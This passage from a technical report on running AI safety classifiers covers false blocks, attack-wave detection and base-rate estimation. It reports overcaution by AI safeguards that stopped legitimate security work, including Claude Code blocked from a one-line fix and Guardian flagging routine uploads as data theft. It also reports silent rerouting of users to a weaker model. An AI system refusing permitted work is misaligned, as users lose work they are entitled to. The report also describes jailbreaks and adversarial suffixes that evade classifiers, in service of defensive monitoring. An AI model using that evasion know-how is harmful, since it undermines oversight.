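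Comparing each request with known jailbreaks and acting on close matches is quicker than retraining. In one method from *Rapid Response*, a language model wrote text-matching rules from example jailbreaks. With one example per attack type, the rules reduced successful attacks of the same types more than 15-fold, but their effectiveness dropped much more on variants than the fine-tuned classifier's did. Matching on meaning instead of exact words tolerates some rewording, but it flags more harmless requests. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary role-playing prompts, so loose matching would also flag ordinary role-playing.

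In the running example, it is better for the provider to block very close matches directly and send only looser ones to the second stage. Escalating all 50,000 copies would bring that stage's load to 105,000 an hour, and this jailbreak might get past it anyway.

### Account limits and bans

If 100 accounts send the 50,000 copies, a limit of ten requests an hour for each account cuts the wave to 1,000 an hour. If 20,000 accounts send them, each account sends only 2.5 on average, and the limit has no effect. A limit on the whole group would work in both cases, but the provider must first identify which accounts belong together.

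Bans have a similar weakness. Suppose the provider bans an account after three blocked requests. An attacker whose prompts the cascade catches 90.25% of the time gets about one harmful answer for every three accounts. With the jailbreak that it catches 20% of the time, each account lasts for 15 requests on average, and 12 of them succeed. A network of 20,000 accounts could send 50,000 copies an hour for six hours before all of them were banned, and would receive 240,000 harmful answers. Bans still force the attacker to create or buy replacement accounts. But if 50,000 curious people each paste the jailbreak once, the rule bans nobody, because no account reaches three blocked requests.

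The period over which the provider counts blocks strongly affects how many honest users it bans. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day gets three to four false blocks a year on average. A rule that bans users after three blocks, with no time limit, would ban about 70% of such users within a year. A rule that requires all three blocks on the same day would almost never ban them. But false blocks are concentrated in certain professions. Even under the same-day rule, a biologist who sends 20 requests a day and has one in ten wrongly blocked would face about a one-in-three chance of a ban every day, so a person should review bans in those fields.

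Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by adding detection tools and sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has not published figures on how well this worked. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most often to set up accounts. Legitimate students, researchers and founders now have to go through the stricter checks too.

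## New groups of legitimate users

The number of blocked requests can also jump when nobody is attacking. If more of a provider's harmless traffic starts to resemble attacks, the false-positive rate rises even if the classifiers and thresholds stay the same.

Suppose the provider in the running example attracts a new group of customers, such as security engineers, who send 100,000 harmless requests an hour. The cascade wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, ten times the usual rate. The new customers make up only 9% of traffic, but they double the number of false blocks from 500 to 1,000 an hour. About 554 extra attacks an hour would add the same number of blocks.

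| Per hour | Quiet hour | With 100,000 newcomers | With 554 extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 590 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| False blocks | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 10 | 64 |
| Precision | 15% | 8% | 54% |
| Escalations | 55,095 | 60,595 or more | 55,621 |

Operators can distinguish the last two columns by reading a sample of blocked requests, but not from a dashboard that shows only the number of blocks. Of 50 randomly chosen blocked requests, about four would be harmful in the newcomers' case and about 27 in the attackers' case. Escalations also differ, because the first stage sends at least 5.5% of the newcomers' requests onward. If it escalated more than a quarter of the newcomers' requests, they would overload the second stage even if attacks didn't increase.

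Extra attacks are a reason to tighten the threshold, while newcomers are a reason to loosen it, at least for them, so mistaking one case for the other makes things worse. A provider that counted the newcomers' 500 blocks as attacks would estimate 654 attacks an hour instead of 100. If it then followed the minimum-cost rule, it would tighten its threshold and block still more newcomers, and those blocks would look like a growing attack.

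### How harmless traffic changes

The false-positive rate is an average across all groups of users, weighted by how much traffic each group sends. It can therefore change even if no group changes its behaviour. A free tier may bring in students with homework about viruses, and a launch in another country brings languages that were rare in the reference traffic. A new coding product attracts people who write login systems and test them for weaknesses.

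Automation changes the traffic even if the customers stay the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that can work on their own for hours or even days. If an agent makes 200 requests in one task and the cascade wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, about 10% of tasks hit at least one false block. At the newcomers' rate of 0.5%, the share of tasks rises to 63%. Both figures treat the requests as independent, but errors within one task probably cluster, which would lower them. A false block that deprives a chat user of one answer may make an agent's whole task fail.

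### What tests have measured

The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues contains the most detailed measurements of such changes. Its long harmless prompts combined coding requests with entire code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. It also included harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that five classifiers flagged and the share of long attacks that they missed.

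| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts | Security questions | Security conversations | Very long coding prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax probe, 20-head version | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 0% |
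| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The four probes look almost equally good on ordinary coding prompts, but on very long ones their false-positive rates range from 0.5% to 82%. The MultiMax probe adds up the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt, so each extra token brings another chance of a false alarm. Averaging over all tokens avoids this, but it dilutes the signal from a short harmful request so much that the probe misses nearly every long attack. The selected probe takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which works much better on both false alarms and missed attacks.

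The results for conversations are less precise. All the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably contained only 61 conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be seven of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

A second stage doesn't necessarily correct these errors. Flash flagged fewer ordinary prompts than the selected probe did, but a larger share of the security questions and conversations.

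Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on harmless security questions acceptable. The overall false-alarm rate depends on how common such questions are. If they make up 1% of harmless traffic and ordinary coding prompts make up the rest, the selected probe flags 0.76% of that traffic. If they make up 10%, it flags 1.3%, and about half of the false alarms fall on people asking about security.

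Anthropic has reported a similar problem with scientists. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, though they don't say by how much. In production the second classifier can clear these requests, but the probe's score still counts towards the verdict.

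Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filters also work in other languages, but the company warns that quality may vary and tells customers to do their own testing. It gives no error rate for those languages. A service that expands into Hindi or Arabic could get more false blocks, more misses, or both.

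### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as high-capability in cybersecurity. The model therefore came with a two-stage cybersecurity monitor, made up of a topic filter followed by a safety reasoner. OpenAI routed some of the traffic classified as high-risk to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

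In this case a new monitor was applied to many existing users, but the mismatch was the same. Programmers send many harmless requests that look like hacking. On a deliberately difficult test set, the safety reasoner's precision was 37.1% for users' prompts and 24.1% for the model's responses, so about three in four of the responses it flagged were not in the high-risk categories. OpenAI chose this setting to catch more dangerous requests and wrote that it would "sometimes accidentally prevent low-risk use". Precision on real traffic could have been quite different.

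A week after the launch, a paying customer noticed that the model had become slower and felt different. The customer's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), includes logs that list GPT-5.2 as the model that answered. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user quotes OpenAI telling affected customers to verify their identity to regain access, and promising to add notices to its products later. Some people had therefore been getting a weaker model without being told.

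OpenAI's documentation page *Cyber Safety* says that the company expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Neither that page nor the launch announcement says how many users were affected or how long the false flags lasted.

Both documents point to calibration as the cause. OpenAI warned on launch day that the monitors might affect legitimate developers "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". Some users blamed a bug that they believed OpenAI had since fixed. Neither document mentions one, though both causes may have contributed. The customer who posted the logs reported that the rerouting returned after an identity check that was supposed to prevent it.

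Even if OpenAI's forecast was right, we can learn little from it about how the affected users fared. In the running example, false blocks of newcomers make up less than 0.05% of all traffic, yet a newcomer who sends 20 requests a day is wrongly blocked once every ten days on average.

OpenAI also applied some checks to whole accounts. Its actual rule is not public, but if three flags were enough to reroute an account, a developer who sends 200 requests a day and has 0.5% of them wrongly flagged would reach that limit in about three days. All 200 daily requests would then go to the weaker model, while a check on each request would reroute only about one a day. OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases. It also planned to let companies that serve many people through the API attach an identifier to each user, so that one person's flags need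 not affect the company's other users.

### Later cases in 2026

Complaints continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog article from April, describes a user whom the classifier flagged for routine work on a program's interface. OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. The same blog's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) counts at least ten substantive complaints between April and July, including one that GPT-5.6's classifiers had made the Codex app unusable for defensive security work.

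These complaints show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar requests went through without trouble. The blog is also a secondary source. Every team member must verify separately according to the blog, but according to OpenAI's documentation, companies can request access for an entire team.

Blocks can also rise suddenly because of a provider's own changes, so the provider should check those before it looks for attackers or newcomers. On 9 July, OpenAI changed the instructions for Guardian, a model that reviews the actions of its coding agent. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Guardian then misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later.

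Anthropic's customers have had similar trouble, and a false block in security work can leave a real weakness unfixed. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for security problems in a product they worked on. The agent found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped it from making the change.

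### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a provider measure a new group's false-positive rate before most of the group arrives. If the provider in the example admits 1% of the newcomers, those users send 24,000 requests a day. The cascade would block about 120 of these requests at the newcomers' rate, compared with about 12 at the ordinary rate. One reviewer can read 120 blocked requests in a day, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

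But the first users must resemble later ones. Early customers may be unusually experienced, and a test in one language reveals little about another. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* notes that GPT-5.3-Codex was at first available only inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. It reached other companies' coding tools from 9 February. OpenAI thus limited where people could use the model but did not start with a small sample of programmers. The customer who noticed the rerouting on 12 February was using Codex itself.

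### Thresholds for each group

A provider can also give the newcomers a higher threshold. Raising it until the cascade blocks only 0.05% of their harmless requests cuts their false blocks from 500 to 50 an hour, but also lowers the detection rate within the group from 90% to about 72%. The 72% estimate assumes that the whole cascade acts as a single classifier with normally distributed scores, and that harmful requests look the same whoever sends them.

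Both ways of setting thresholds raise a fairness objection. A single threshold wrongly blocks newcomers' requests at ten times the rate for existing users, while separate thresholds can treat the same text differently depending on the sender's group. No choice of thresholds gives both groups the same false-positive rate and the same detection rate, because the classifier is worse at telling the newcomers' harmless requests from attacks. Better training data for the newcomers' kind of work could reduce the conflict, but that takes time.

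The objection is much stronger against some group thresholds than others. Raising the threshold in Hindi because the classifier misreads harmless Hindi corrects the provider's own error. Lowering it for everyone in a country because some accounts there have launched attacks penalizes innocent people for what others did. Language and country are also closely tied to ethnicity, so a provider needs a much better reason to tighten the threshold by country than by an account's own record.

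### Trusted access and impostors

Attackers have a reason to join any group with a higher blocking threshold. If people can join the newcomers' group just by saying they are security engineers, all the attackers will say so. The table shows what happens when the higher threshold prevents 450 false blocks an hour.

| Attacks per hour | Share that gets into the group | Extra misses per hour | Worthwhile if a miss is less than |
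|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 18 | 25 times as bad as a false block |
| 100 | 1% | 0.2 | 2,500 times as bad |
| 50,000 | 100% | 9,150 | 0.05 times as bad |
| 50,000 | 1% | 92 | 5 times as bad |

A looser threshold is therefore reasonable only for a group that is hard to join. Even then, a provider should reconsider it during an attack wave.

OpenAI responded with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. OpenAI checks people because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. In its example, a user's request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could be the start of a repair or an attack. By April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, vetted security organisations and researchers could also apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less.

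An identity check establishes only who someone is, and criminals can steal or buy a verified account. OpenAI therefore still monitors trusted users and can withdraw their access if they frequently seek help with harmful actions.

Identity checks also burden honest users. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, one user complains about having to provide a government ID and a selfie video on top of paying $2,400 a year. techtipsy objects that Anthropic's equivalent programme takes several business days, requires an ID or passport, and makes customers give up exemptions from data retention, which matters to anyone with confidential code. techtipsy also argues that criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed. That argument is weaker where the guarded model can do things the best open models can't.

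Verification suits people who do security work every day, but it makes little sense for a programmer who fixes one login page a year. OpenAI says it wants very few users to need verification. People who only occasionally do security work need a classifier that makes fewer mistakes, or at least mistakes that do less harm.

### Appeals and weaker models

An appeal can correct a mistake and supply an example for retraining. The newcomers in the example receive 12,000 false blocks a day, so if one in 20 leads to an appeal, the provider gets 600 appeals a day. Many would concern harmless requests close to the threshold, which are hard to find in ordinary traffic. Attackers can appeal too, so someone has to check the appeals before using them. Users also have to be able to appeal after the classifier has flagged them. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* cites a user who reported that false flags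 had blocked the trusted-access verification itself.

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model usually does less harm than refusing it, but only if the provider tells the user. A programmer who doesn't know about the switch may spend hours on bad code and blame the better model, when they could have checked the answer more carefully, rephrased the request or appealed. Users also complain less about switches they don't know about, so the provider's false-positive rate looks lower than it is. OpenAI later showed the name of the responding model in its API logs and added a notice to its command-line tool, along with a command for reporting mistakes.

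## Detecting a shift and estimating the new base rate

Before a provider can respond to an attack wave, it has to notice that traffic has changed and estimate how much of it is now harmful. Live requests arrive without labels, so both tasks start from the classifiers' scores. A large provider handles enough traffic to notice a change fairly easily. Estimating the base rate is also easy if the attacks resemble earlier ones, but the estimate can be badly wrong if they don't.

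### Comparing recent scores with a reference

A common drift monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures how far apart two sets of scores are. The provider stores the scores of some reference traffic and keeps a sliding window of the most recent scores, say the last 100. For every possible score x, the monitor computes the share of scores at or below x in each set. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

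D = largest value of |share at or below x in the window − share at or below x in the reference|

The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold, and it doesn't need to examine the text of the requests. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that in a pure prior shift, under mild conditions, the distribution of a classifier's outputs changes if and only if the base rate changes.

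A small window can find only large shifts. In a pure prior shift, random variation aside,

D = change in base rate × largest gap between the harmful and harmless score distributions

The second factor can't exceed 1. With the normally distributed first-stage scores used earlier for the running example, it is about 0.89. A wave of 50,000 attacks an hour raises the base rate by 4.75 percentage points, so D is about 0.04. But in a window of 100 requests, chance alone pushes D above 0.136 one time in 20, even with a perfect reference. With a window of 10,000 requests, that limit falls to 0.0136, and the wave stands out clearly. The provider in the example receives 10,000 requests in about 34 seconds. (A monitor that tests continually needs a higher limit, because every new window is another chance of a false alarm.)

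### Adding up small deviations

A sliding window discards old evidence. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page proposed in 1954, instead keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their usual level:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is the latest score, measured in standard deviations above the ordinary mean. The allowance k pulls the total C back towards zero on ordinary traffic, and the monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly.

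An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent scores more weight than old ones:

zₜ = λ × xₜ + (1 − λ) × zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the latest score and λ is between 0 and 1. After a short start-up period, the monitor raises an alarm when z is more than L × σ × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)) from the ordinary mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and L sets the width of the limits. A smaller λ gives more weight to older scores. Roberts introduced the method in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*.

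The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares both methods against a rule that raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Single-value rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
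| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The running methods find small shifts about four times as fast with fewer false alarms, and are slightly slower on very large ones.

Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones, and the exchange is favourable. For a CUSUM that adds up log likelihood ratios, *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the relationship. The average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the limit b, while the average delay grows only in proportion to it:

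delay ≈ b ÷ KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average evidence that each new observation provides for the change. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) credits Lorden with showing in 1971 that no method can detect a change faster than this rate of evidence allows when false alarms have to be very rare.

In the running example, the provider could apply such a CUSUM to the cascade's blocks. If it tunes the sum to a wave of 50,000 varied attacks, each block adds about 4.3 and each unblocked request subtracts about 0.04. A limit of 23 gives very roughly one false alarm a year. The table shows the approximate delays at that limit, with the sum tuned separately to each wave.

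| Wave | Share of traffic blocked | Requests before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (quiet hour) | 0.059% | | |
| 1,000 varied attacks an hour | 0.14% | 57,000 | 3.4 minutes |
| 50,000 copies of a jailbreak caught 20% of the time | 1.0% | 1,200 | 4 seconds |
| 50,000 varied attacks an hour | 4.35% | 160 | half a second |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer would add only about 20% to these delays.

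These figures are best cases because they assume that requests are independent and that ordinary traffic never changes. In the last row, about seven blocks in half a second set off the alarm, and a single harmless program that keeps resending a blocked request could produce that many. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change can come from the model, its tools or the refusal policy as well as from the prompts. Even when the prompts have changed, a group of harmless new users can raise the number of blocks as much as an attack does.

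### Leong's tests on safety classifiers

Leong tested the KS monitor on four safety classifiers: DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts from one of five collections:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
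- jailbreaks from public databases
- harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes

Two window sizes and 20 random seeds brought the total to 800 runs. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

A run counted as a validated detection if the alarm came after the switch and the monitor raised no alarm on a paired stream of harmless prompts. This happened in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The monitor raised an alarm in every run, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms, either before the switch or on the paired stream. The average delay was 39.7 requests with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

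The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. With ShieldGemma's scores, detecting the reworded prompts took 86 requests and detecting the adversarial suffixes took only 28. With DeBERTa's scores, it took 28 and 37 requests, respectively. A provider should therefore tune the monitor separately for each stage of a cascade.

The 86.8% comes from a very easy kind of shift, in which the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%, far beyond any wave in the running example. The collections were also small and contained errors. In 200 of the 300 long texts, the test program cut off the harmful passage before scoring, so the monitor detected only the unfamiliar harmless text around it. Some of the reworded and Singlish prompts were refusals from the model that was supposed to rewrite them.

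False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. They occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier, and each stream was only 500 prompts long. At those rates, a provider with a million requests an hour would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms an hour. It would need much stricter limits, and longer windows to compensate.

Leong's simulation of smaller shifts is closer to a real wave. Harmful prompts made up a constant share of the stream, between 4% and 30%. The KS monitor with a 100-request window needed a share of 20% to detect at least 80% of the shifts, and its average delay at that share was 365 requests. CUSUM could detect a share of 4% after about 930 requests, and EWMA did about equally well. At a share of 12%, CUSUM raised an alarm after 88 requests, while the KS monitor took 1,421 and detected just over half of the shifts.

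The formula for D helps explain the difference, because a 4% share can't move D by more than about 0.04. But the simulation drew its scores from an approximately normal distribution and started every monitor at the exact moment of the shift. The actual false-alarm rates also differed, at 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA.

A larger reference sample also helps the monitor detect shifts. In another experiment, harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of the stream. The KS monitor detected four of ten shifts with a reference of 100 scores and all ten with a reference of 500. Leong withdrew an earlier claim that a more elaborate test was better at finding weak shifts, because its advantage had come from a larger reference sample.

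Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using the mixed traffic. Creative writing caused most of the false alarms, even though Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe. Live traffic would still include such prompts, so its false-alarm rate could be higher.

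It is unclear whether CUSUM handles mixed traffic better. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness. A provider that wants to use CUSUM for its sensitivity to small shifts would first have to test it on its own traffic.

### Attacks that score as safe

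All of these monitors depend on attacks changing the scores. Leong also streamed 22 prompts with suffixes that a program had optimised to make DeBERTa score the prompts as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard scored the same prompts as dangerous, and the monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 prompts, so these counts illustrate the problem but don't give a reliable detection rate.

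Comparing two classifiers on the same request worked better. After such an attack, DeBERTa scored 49 prompts as safe. Llama Guard's score differed enough to raise an alarm for 37 of them, and Text-Moderation's for 46. But an attacker who can optimise against both classifiers can defeat the comparison. In a test with two versions of DeBERTa, both initially scored 13 prompts as unsafe, and the attack got six of them past both.

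A provider can compare a cascade's two stages on attacks that fool the first stage only if it sends the second stage some of the requests that the first stage cleared.

### From the flag rate to the base rate

Once an alarm has gone off, the provider can estimate the new base rate from the share of requests that the cascade flags. This flag rate has two parts:

flag rate = detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

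Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers.

In the running example with 50,000 varied attacks, the cascade blocks 45,625 of 1,050,000 requests, a flag rate of 4.35%. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 90.25%, the estimated base rate is 4.76%, which is correct.

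When attacks are rare, the formula is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate, because most flags are then false positives. Suppose the provider believes this rate is 0.05%. If it is actually 0.06%, the estimated base rate in the quiet hour is 0.021%, twice the true value. If it is actually 0.04%, the estimate is negative. During the wave, the same errors change the estimate by about 0.01 percentage points, which is small relative to the higher base rate.

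*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, had the same problem. Only about one report in 1,000 was a true case, so even a very small false-positive rate would have made the corrected count meaningless. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that had already matched a search, where true cases were about 1,000 times as common.

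A new kind of attack causes a worse error, because the detection rate in the formula is out of date. If the 50,000 attacks are copies of a jailbreak that the cascade catches 20% of the time, the flag rate is 1.0% and the formula gives a base rate of 1.05%, although the true base rate is still 4.76%.

| Attacks per hour | Flag rate | Estimated base rate | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | 0.059% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
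| 50,000 varied | 4.35% | 4.76% | 4.76% |
| 50,000 copies, 20% caught | 1.00% | 1.05% | 4.76% |
| 100 ordinary and 50,000 copies, none caught | 0.056% | 0.007% | 4.77% |

In the last row, the estimate falls as the wave arrives, because the undetected copies add to total traffic but not to the flags. An alarm that responds only to a rising flag rate would also miss the wave.

The provider's estimate of its misses is even further off. It would infer from the 1.05% in the third row that the cascade missed about 1,100 of about 11,000 attacks an hour, when it actually missed 40,000. More data can't correct this, since a flag rate of 1.0% could result from a base rate of 1.05% with 90.25% of attacks caught, 4.76% with 20% caught, or 19% with 5% caught.

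If the cascade catches almost none of the attacks, the formula stops working. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it requires the detection rate to exceed the false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the two rates are close.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case from another field, an AI agent that took food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With zero flags, no correction could recover the true defect rate. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A language model had marked possible defects in many conversations, but nobody had connected its verdicts to the gate.

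### Other ways to estimate the base rate

The flag rate uses only one fact about each request, whether the cascade flagged it. Expectation-maximisation, which Saerens and colleagues adapted for this problem, uses the full probability that the classifier assigns. It repeats two steps:

1. Adjust each request's probability of being harmful to the current estimate of the base rate, using Bayes' rule.
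2. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate.

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful on an ordinary day. The classifier gives 4.5% of requests a 20% chance of being harmful and the rest a 0.1% chance. Then one day, 10% of requests get the higher value. The average probability is now 2.1%, but this is too low because the classifier still assumes the old base rate. Adjusting all the probabilities to a base rate of 2.1% raises their average to 3.6%, and another round raises it to 5.2%. With more rounds, the estimate settles at 7.3%.

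Alexandari and colleagues proved that the function this procedure maximises is concave, so the estimate can't get stuck on a false peak, though the method needs calibrated probabilities. They also found that the starting base rate should be the classifier's average prediction on reference traffic, not the share of harmful labels there. If the two differ, the estimate drifts away from the old base rate even when nothing has changed.

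Confusion-matrix inversion, the method that Lipton and colleagues analysed, does not require calibrated probabilities. The provider uses labelled reference traffic to measure how often the classifier gives each verdict to each true class, then finds the mix of classes that would produce the verdicts it now observes. The flag-rate formula is the two-class case of this method. With more classes, the method can distinguish, for example, a rise in cyberattack requests from a rise in biology requests, even if the classifier sometimes confuses them.

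The method assumes that the classifier's verdicts distinguish the classes and that every class in the new traffic also appears in the reference traffic. A new jailbreak can violate the second assumption because it is in effect a new class. The estimate also becomes less accurate when the classifier separates the classes poorly. In tests by Alexandari and colleagues, expectation-maximisation generally did at least as well as this method, provided they first corrected systematic errors in the probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats the two methods as members of one family.

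More recent methods update the estimate one request at a time. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) describes an estimator that combines each new prediction with a running estimate and a prior belief about the class shares. This suits live traffic because the provider doesn't have to reprocess old requests. In their analysis, Hu and Barria found that an estimator that adapts quickly to a wave also fluctuates more on ordinary days.

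*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a method that counts a batch's most confident predictions first, then works down to the less confident ones, updating the estimated base rate after each. The method needs only the most likely label to be right, not the exact probability, but it assumes that the classifier is confident about most cases and almost always right about those. A jailbreak that gets a very low score breaks this assumption at the first step, because the method counts it as a confident harmless case.

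Both papers tested their methods on image collections, not on safety traffic. Like the older methods, these assume that harmful and harmless requests each look as they did before. A provider can partly check this assumption by testing whether any mix of the old harmful and harmless score distributions reproduces the new one. A poor fit is a warning that a new kind of request has arrived. The check misses attacks that score exactly like harmless requests, so a good fit is little reassurance.

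### Random audits of unflagged traffic

To find missed attacks, the provider has to label a random sample of the requests that the cascade lets through. The sample must include requests that the first stage cleared, and the labels must come from people or from a model that doesn't share the cascade's weaknesses.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request, the sample size n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the harmful share of unflagged traffic. For small p, this gives

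n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Estimating p takes a much larger sample. For a 95% interval of plus or minus a fraction r of p,

n ≈ 3.84 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

| Harmful share of unflagged traffic | Sample to find at least one | Sample to estimate the share to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.85% (50,000 copies, 20% caught) | 77 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.001% (quiet hour) | 300,000 | 9,600,000 |

An audit can't measure the miss rate on a quiet day at a reasonable cost, but it can find a large wave of missed attacks quickly. If the provider in the example audits 1,000 unflagged requests an hour, evenly spaced, it samples the first copy of the jailbreak after about a minute and a half on average and finds about 38 copies in an hour. Combined with the 10,000 copies that the cascade blocked, that count puts the base rate between about 3.6% and 5.9%, compared with 1.05% from the flag-rate formula. With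 only 1,000 copies an hour, the audit would find fewer than one an hour.

The best-documented audit system belongs to Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily sample of what users saw, which a language model labels. Typical budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, let the company detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. (These are relative changes, so a share of 0.100% would have to reach about 0.106%.)

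Pinterest gives riskier-looking items a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this by giving those items less weight in the estimate. At the same labelling budget, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the estimate stays essentially unbiased even when the risk scores are poor. Poor scores do make it less precise, and in a simulation with badly degraded scores, the confidence interval was 63% wider.

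In a safety cascade, a jailbreak that fools the first stage gets a low risk score, so an audit weighted by risk rarely selects the requests it is meant to find. A provider could instead choose half of the sample uniformly at random and weight the rest by risk. In the example, the 500 random requests an hour would still include about 19 copies of the jailbreak.

The labels also contain errors and are subject to the base-rate fallacy, so Dobi and colleagues tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false positives. In the running example's quiet hour, a labelling model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests would produce about 100 false positives for every real missed attack. But people could check these false positives, because an hourly audit of 1,000 requests would produce only about one. Pinterest similarly has experts review the most influential positives before it accepts a sudden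 rise as real.

People also need to read some of the requests that the labelling model labels harmless, since it may mislabel a new jailbreak too. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model. In a test where a question-answering system began to receive prompts it couldn't answer, this triggered an alarm sooner. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates of the system's error rate.

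## Recalibrating while the attack continues

Suppose the provider in the running example has detected a wave of 50,000 varied attacks an hour and estimated the new base rate at 4.76%. It can now recalibrate, which means resetting its thresholds, or its conversion of scores into probabilities, to fit the new traffic. The data it uses includes requests that the attackers are still sending.

### One update, step by step

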